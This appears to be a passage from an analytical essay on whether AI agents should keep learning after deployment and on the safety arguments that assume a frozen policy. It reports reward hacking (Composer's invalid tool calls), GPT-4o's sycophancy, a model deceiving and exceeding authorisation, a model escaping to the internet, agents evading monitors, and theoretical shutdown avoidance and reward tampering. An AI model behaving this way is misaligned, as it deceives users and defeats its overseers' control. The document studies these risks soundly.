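Behdin and colleagues illustrate gradual change with a simulated pendulum that an agent must swing upright and keep there while its joint rusts. One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps, while another used a copy of the first agent's policy that was up to 30,000 steps old. The copy did equally well without rust once learning had converged, but it fell behind when the joint rusted because it hadn't learned to push hard enough. The pattern was similar across 30 runs. The size of the gap depends on how much the joint rusts between copies, which the researchers chose, and they add that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

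### Systems that learn from their users

Cursor Tab, a programming tool that suggests a user's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. A suggestion's expected reward is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, so the best policy makes suggestions only above that threshold. The company trains the model with a policy-gradient method that needs data from the current policy, so it must release each new version to users before computing the next update, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

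The company later used a similar method for Composer, a language model that does programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the model, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

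Lyft, a ride-hailing company, uses reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system estimates what a driver at each place and time can expect to earn, and updates these values in real time by TD learning. Suppose the value is 225 dollars where a driver is now. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, a 45-dollar trip to a place where the value is 190 gains the driver 45 + 190 − 225 = 10 dollars. A 30-dollar trip to a place where the value is 215 gains 20, so the system prefers the cheaper trip.

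Lyft tested the system for a month in 2021 by switching it on and off across whole regions. It couldn't run the test by giving the system to half of its users, because both halves would compete for the same drivers.

A fourth system suggests search queries on the homepage of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. According to *AIGQ* (2026), it can update its policy every day using rewards based on clicks. The table shows what each company compared its system with.

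| System | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | the previous model | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Composer | a control version in an A/B test | edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often; 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies |
| Lyft | matching without reinforcement learning | 13% fewer requests with no driver available; over $30 million in extra revenue a year |
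| Taobao | no daily updates | higher click-through rate over ten days |

These results show that companies can run such systems at scale, but most provide little evidence about whether learning should continue. Cursor Tab's new model might have done just as well if the company had frozen it on release. It improved mainly by making fewer unwanted suggestions. The model showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so with the same number of requests, users would have accepted about 1 per cent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

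At Lyft, the older algorithm didn't take drivers' future earnings into account, so the improvement may come from considering those earnings rather than from learning in real time. Some separate evidence suggests that real-time learning matters. In Miami, the estimated values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and were close to them again by the end of the week. Azagirre and colleagues note that earlier systems elsewhere kept their values fixed for an extended time, such as a week, and could have missed this change. The Taobao test best isolates the effect of updating, but it was short and didn't include weekly or monthly retraining.

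Learning from users also gives a model more chances to exploit errors in its reward. Composer's developers originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers noticed and changed the reward both times. Even an accurate record of what users accept can be a poor measure of what helps them. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour short, simple suggestions.

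Other projects aim to apply this kind of training to language models more generally. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes extracting lessons from a model's interactions with users and then training them into its weights. Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* describes a framework from Princeton University that trains a model on live conversations while it runs on the user's own infrastructure.

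### The case for freezing

Some agents have nothing left to learn. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so further learning can't improve its results. The pendulum without rust is a less extreme case.

A frozen policy is also easier to test, because developers can examine it at length before release and the policy they tested is the one people use. In *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM architect Gabe Goodhart says that AI relies on fixed weights to build trust and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy can become unsafe as the world around it changes. This is a good reason to repeat the tests, but an agent that keeps learning also needs repeated tests, and its developers have less time to run them. Composer's developers, for example,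 have to fit theirs into a five-hour cycle.

Long training can also damage a neural network's ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. Behdin and colleagues list it among the challenges for continual learning algorithms and cite a 2024 study by Dohare and colleagues. One possible cause involves a common type of unit that outputs max(0, wx + b), where x is the input and training adjusts w and b. Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1, and w is 1. If an update lowers b to −2, the output is zero for every input. The gradient is then also zero, so ordinary training can't change w or b again. A single very large reward could cause such an update. A network that loses many units this way is less able to learn anything new.

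A network may also lose what it learned earlier. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how new training can overwrite old knowledge in a language model, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers who retrain a model periodically can reduce this risk by mixing old and new data. A continual learner can reduce it only if it keeps its old data or protects what it knows in some other way.

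Language models can adapt without any change to their weights, because their answers depend on the text in their context. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that models would still need to update their weights even if six months of work experience fitted into the context, because a context can't keep growing indefinitely and anything learned there is lost unless it returns to the weights. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite context is enough for continual learning. By Abel and colleagues' definition, a model that adapts only through its context has stopped learning if the basis consists of its possible weights, but may still be learning if the basis consists of policies that ignore the context.

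### Comparing continued learning with retraining

Developers usually retrain a policy from time to time rather than freeze it forever, and Behdin and colleagues accept that this is also a way of learning. An agent whose developers keep retraining it may never settle on one policy either. Behdin and colleagues mainly object that people outside the agent decide when and how to update it, and that its performance declines between updates.

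How much accuracy an agent loses by not learning between updates depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose the market's average profit drifts by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of 0.3 euros, and daily profits vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 euros. A cart that updates its estimate every day with a step size of 0.1 has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.97 euros. If the owner instead used a fixed estimate and periodically replaced it with the learning cart's latest one, the error would be 1.10 euros with weekly replacement, 1.50 with monthly and about 4.2 with yearly. Weekly retraining would be nearly as good as continual learning here, but not if the drift were faster.

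A company could settle the dispute for its own system by randomly assigning users to several copies of the same model. It would freeze one copy, update another continually and retrain the others daily, weekly or monthly, with equal computing budgets. Some of the retrained copies should start from the original weights each time, so that they can't gradually lose plasticity. Where users affect one another, as at Lyft, the company would have to alternate between the copies over time. The test should last for many retraining cycles and measure something other than the training reward, such as whether users keep the suggested code for months.

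If Behdin and colleagues are right, the continually updated copy should stay ahead of the retrained ones, with a larger lead over those retrained less often. If weekly retraining did just as well, developers could keep the advantages of a fixed policy between updates with little loss of performance. If the continual learner started ahead but fell behind the copies retrained from the original weights, loss of plasticity or forgetting would be a likely cause.

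## Safety arguments that need an agent to have stopped changing

Safety arguments differ in what they assume about change, and they often leave the assumption unstated. The table sets out four common arguments.

| Argument | What it assumes about change | Do frozen weights ensure this? |
|---|---|---|
| A system tested before release will behave the same afterwards | The policy has stopped changing, and so have the situations it meets | Only for the policy |
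| Theorems about optimal policies describe trained agents | The policy has converged to an optimum, or close to one | No, since developers can freeze a bad policy |
| Dangerous exploration ends with training | Exploration has stopped, not merely become rare | No, since a frozen policy can still act at random |
| Risk begins at deployment | Nothing needs to have converged, but a changing agent can do no harm before release | No, since freezing comes too late |

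### Tests before release

The first argument has four premises. The tests must resemble the situations in which people will use the system, and they must reveal any harmful behaviour. The system must not behave differently because someone is testing it. Finally, the policy must have stopped changing by the time of the tests. If it only converges, later behaviour will still be close to tested behaviour, provided the tests came late enough.

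Developers can't infer that an agent has stopped changing from a learning curve that has levelled off. Schaul and colleagues found that each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 per cent of states after scores had stopped rising. Very different policies can earn the same average reward. For example, if a coffee cart can take two equally fast roads to the market and one passes a school, it earns 12 euros a day whether it passes the school every morning or never.

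Rare failures also barely change an average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a new failure in one answer out of 10,000 lowers the average by at most 0.0001. That is far smaller than the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions, which is about 0.016 if the system answers about half of them correctly. Developers would need to check about 30,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

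Freezing the weights guarantees the fourth premise but not the others. Behdin and colleagues point out that the best-known successes with frozen policies came in environments that were stationary or easy to simulate, or in deployments that were brief or localised. In those cases, tests could resemble actual use. In other settings, a fixed policy may fail because its environment changes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes and used up one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered boxes, the trained policy still collected many keys, most of which were useless.

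A fixed policy can also behave differently when it is being tested. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards. If a system fails on one request in ten but never on one it recognises as a test, running more tests that it recognises will not expose the problem.

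Even without such recognition, tests may miss what happens in longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

### Why frozen weights do not fix behaviour

A language model's weights determine how it maps its input to probabilities for the next token. The input includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the conversation so far, any stored notes about the user, and the output of any tools the model uses. Freezing the weights fixes this mapping, but the inputs can still change.

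For example, a frozen model might give a harmful answer in 0.01 per cent of ordinary conversations and 5 per cent of long, emotional ones. If one conversation in a thousand is long and emotional, the overall rate is about 0.015 per cent. If people start using the model for personal advice and that share rises to one in ten, the overall rate becomes 0.51 per cent, 34 times higher.

Memory can change an agent's behaviour in ways that look just like learning. A cart with the fixed rule "go wherever the average in the notebook is higher" will change its destination as the notebook fills up. A tester who saw the cart only with an empty notebook would be wrong about its later behaviour. New tools can change the consequences of the same behaviour. A wrong command does no damage if the model can only display it, but may delete a customer's files if the model can run it.

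Safety engineers deal with this by first drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then arguing that the system is safe under stated operating conditions, as Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. If the boundary includes only the weights, the argument leaves out the memory and tools, which the developer also controls. If the boundary is too wide, the developer must answer for things it can't control. Long doubts that these methods carry over easily to highly capable AI, because applying them raises unsolved scientific questions about agents.

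### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened despite the company's testing before the release.

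The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when the developers tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The combined model still did well in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

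The tests didn't measure the harmful behaviour, so the failure didn't require any change in the weights after testing. The A/B test was particularly weak evidence because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward had also favoured answers that users liked. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A short test can miss such effects even if the model doesn't change.

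The repair shows how much behaviour can change without new weights. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it edited the system prompt, which it says mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also found that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

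Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI has since cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Good results for one version therefore don't necessarily carry over to the next, even when the version numbers suggest a small change.

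### Theorems about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose the cart comes to a junction where the left turn leads to a yard with one pitch and the right turn leads to a square with two. Once the cart has chosen a pitch, it stays there forever, and only its long-run profit counts. There are six ways to assign daily profits of 1, 2 and 3 euros to the three pitches. The best pitch is on the right in four of them, so turning right is optimal for twice as many assignments as turning left. If turning left meant being switched off, avoiding it would be optimal under most reward functions.

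This counting argument doesn't depend on how large the rewards are. If the 3 euros were 3 million, the best pitch would still be on the right in four cases out of six. But the theorems cover only finite MDPs, so they don't apply to cases like the cart's payout game, where no policy is optimal.

Applying the result to a trained agent requires assuming that training brings its policy to an optimum, or close enough that it makes the same choices. Freezing the agent does not support this assumption, because developers can freeze an agent on the first day of training. The evidence on early settling counts against the assumption. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their theorems do not prove that future superintelligent agents will seek power.

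Later work replaces optimality with weaker conditions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli require only that changing the agent's target, such as its reward function, can redirect its choices. A cart that tried each pitch for ten days and then settled at the one with the highest average would sometimes choose the wrong pitch. But its method treats all pitches alike, so over the six assignments it would still end up on the right-hand side two thirds of the time. The result would not apply to a cart that turned left whatever the profits were because it had a strong habit of doing so and almost never explored.

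*Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) assumes that an agent has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards. Under further simplifying assumptions, it proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. The policy doesn't have to be optimal for the training reward in every situation, but the agent must have a goal and pursue it competently. Ngo and colleagues say that how far existing policies do this is an important open question. For power-seeking, then, whether training gives agents goals that carry over to new situations matters more than whether the policy has stopped changing.

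### An agent that keeps learning in use

Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training and deployment are separate and that developers don't keep updating the deployed system. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne instead consider an agent that keeps learning from its reward while it acts.

In one example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or the reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

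The experiment may be worthwhile even for an agent that thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the box always shows 0.8, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. If the hypothesis is true, receiving 1 instead of 0.8 forever is worth an extra 0.2 × 100 = 20. The experiment is therefore worth about 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 on average, which may be more than the reward lost by running it.

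If the reward rises to 1, the agent learns that it should control what the camera sees. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would then try to secure its reward against any interference, including by people, and that the results could be catastrophic. The rewards in their argument are bounded, so limiting reward doesn't remove this incentive.

Pre-release tests could be accurate and still give no warning, because the agent may behave well until it runs the experiment. Freezing the weights before then would stop the agent from learning the result through training, but it might still learn it through its memory. If the agent had already run the experiment in training, freezing would preserve what it had learned. Freezing also does little about the risk Ngo and colleagues describe, that an agent acquires a harmful goal during training and pursues it after release.

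Besides continued learning, the argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assumes that the agent plans ahead, understands the value of information, and has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended. Turner's objection that a sensible agent may avoid experiences that would change its goals applies here too. An agent that already cared about the world rather than the number it receives would have no reason to cover the camera.

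### Exploration after training

The third argument treats exploration as part of the training algorithm, so that it ends when training does. The algorithm's exploration does end then, but a frozen policy may still choose some actions at random. Suppose developers freeze an ε-greedy cart with ε = 0.01, and every morning it chooses between continuing along the quay and driving down the ramp to the harbour. It will drive down on about one day in 200, or about 18 times in ten years. If each trip has a 1 per cent chance of ending in the water, the cart has about a one in six chance of sinking in that time. Because its weights are frozen, it can't learn from earlier trips to avoid the ramp.

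Developers can avoid this by always using the greedy action, but that makes a different policy, so they have to test the greedy policy itself. The best action for an agent that explores may not be the best one for an agent that doesn't, as in Singh and colleagues' three-state example. Language models usually keep some randomness in use, because developers often sample each token from the model's probabilities.

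Switching off random choices doesn't stop exploration that the agent has learned as a skill. A programming agent might run an unfamiliar command to see what it does and use the result in its next step. The information goes into its context, so this works even with frozen weights. OpenAI makes the related point that its long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

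Supporters of the argument can point out that training usually makes exploration rare, as the loss of entropy in language models shows. But in a system as busy as Cursor Tab, an action with a one-in-a-million chance per request would still happen about 400 times a day. Rarity is enough when mistakes are small and reversible, but not for the destructive exploration discussed earlier, which can do lasting damage the first time it happens.

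### Risk before deployment

The fourth argument places no limit on how much the policy changes during training, because it assumes that an unreleased agent can't affect anything outside training. That assumption was reasonable for TD-Gammon, which could only play backgammon, but it is less reasonable for an agent that writes programs and uses computer networks during training.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that the company paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

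For the most dangerous systems, OpenAI had already abandoned the assumption that risk begins at deployment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a risk area needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote more generally that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The fourth argument is therefore defensible only for agents that are too weak to escape or do damage during training, or that have no access to anything they could damage.

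### Safety cases for training

If training is risky, developers need a reason to think that each stage of it is safe. Other industries use safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Before the 2026 incidents, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

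OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines:

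- *Alignment training.* Developers should avoid rewarding exploits, check training tasks with AI agents and by hand, and track whether models recognise tests. Too much test recognition should block further progress.
- *Containment.* Developers should strengthen the isolated environments in which agents train, and use versions of the model from the current run to look for ways out.
- *Monitoring.* A live system should detect harmful actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Records of what agents did should be tamper-proof.

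None of these measures requires the policy to have settled. Containment and monitoring are meant to work while the policy changes, and the tests for recognition can be repeated during a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two months later, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release. The company relies more on isolation during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to more people and tools.

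Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making safety cases the main control on AI progress. He argues that no one yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve dangerous models on weak grounds, and companies would continue as before with the auditors' approval. He also warns that blocking only dangerous deployments may come too late and does not prevent the theft of a company's methods. OpenAI's proposal partly answers the timing objection because it applies before training continues, but it does not answer the objection that the safety cases may be unsound.

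### How the law treats systems that change

Regulators have had to decide when a changed system is still the one they approved. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes systems that adapt after deployment in its definition of AI systems. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider must assess such a system's conformity with the Act before putting it on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

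Under the Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The provider must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and monitor the system after it goes on sale.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits a plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's guidance covers both updates that people make and updates that software makes automatically.

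For example, a plan for software that detects tumours in scans might allow monthly retraining on new scans if each version detects at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a test set. The plan would not cover retraining the software to detect a different disease. In effect, the regulator approves a rule for changing the policy instead of a single policy.

Such a rule depends on its tests, which an inadequate version can pass by luck. Suppose each new version's true detection rate for tumours is 88 per cent, which is too low, and the manufacturer tests each version on a fresh sample of 500. Each has about a 9 per cent chance of passing, so over twelve monthly attempts the chance that at least one passes is about 70 per cent. Providers also have to describe changes in advance. A narrow description may rule out useful learning, while a broad one may permit changes that nobody has thought through.

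General-purpose models such as GPT-4o come under a different part of the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses these models under European and Californian law. It covers models deployed externally and, for the risk that a model might circumvent oversight, some used only internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It will also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk. New integrations can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

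### Arguments that allow for change

A safety argument can work without a fixed policy if developers limit how much the policy changes, repeat the tests at the right times, or detect harmful changes quickly.

Small updates can still make rare failures much more likely, so limiting the size of each update does not by itself make change safe. Suppose each update may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.0002 nats from the previous version. No kind of answer can then become more than one percentage point more or less likely in a single update. But a failure that starts with a probability of one in a million can become about 63 times as likely after one update, and can reach almost 0.9 per cent after ten.

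Developers can instead limit the total distance from the tested version. With the same limit of 0.0002 nats, the failure would then never become more than 63 times as likely, however many updates the agent received. A stricter rule would stop the probability of any complete answer from rising above twice its value in the tested version, so no failure could become more than twice as likely. But these limits also restrict useful learning, since an agent that can only double the probability of a good but rare answer will still hardly ever give it. Developers can check the limits on only a sample of inputs, and a neural network's behavior can change on the others. The limits also don't cover changes in memory, tools or users.

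*Re-testing triggers* are events after which old test results no longer count. A trigger can be a date, an update, a new tool, or a shift in how people use the system. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that developers' policies typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to matter. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, but afterwards concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Testing everything after every change is expensive, though. Composer's developer releases a new version every five hours. To detect failures that occur once in 10,000 answers, a developer on that schedule would have to run about 30,000 tests on each version. Computers could do this for failures that a program can recognise, but experts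 could not read that many answers. A six-month review would be of little use for a system that changes so often.

*Monitoring of drift* compares the system in use with the system as tested. Developers can put the same questions to every version, which reveals changes in the weights but not in how people use the system. To detect both, they must examine real use. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 conversations a day and normally finds harmful answers in one of them. An alarm set to go off at five or more will give a false alarm about once in nine months. If the true rate rises fivefold, the alarm has a 56 per cent chance of going off on any given day, so the developer will usually know within two days. By then, a service with ten million conversations a day will have given thousands of harmful answers.

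This calculation assumes that the monitor recognises harm. A monitor that counted thumbs-down ratings could have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because many users liked the flattery. A capable agent might also avoid the monitor. The Straits Times reported that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified the fixes. Even a perfect monitor detects a harmful action only once the agent has begun it. If the action is irreversible, the developer must be able to stop it before it is complete or prevent the agent from attempting it.
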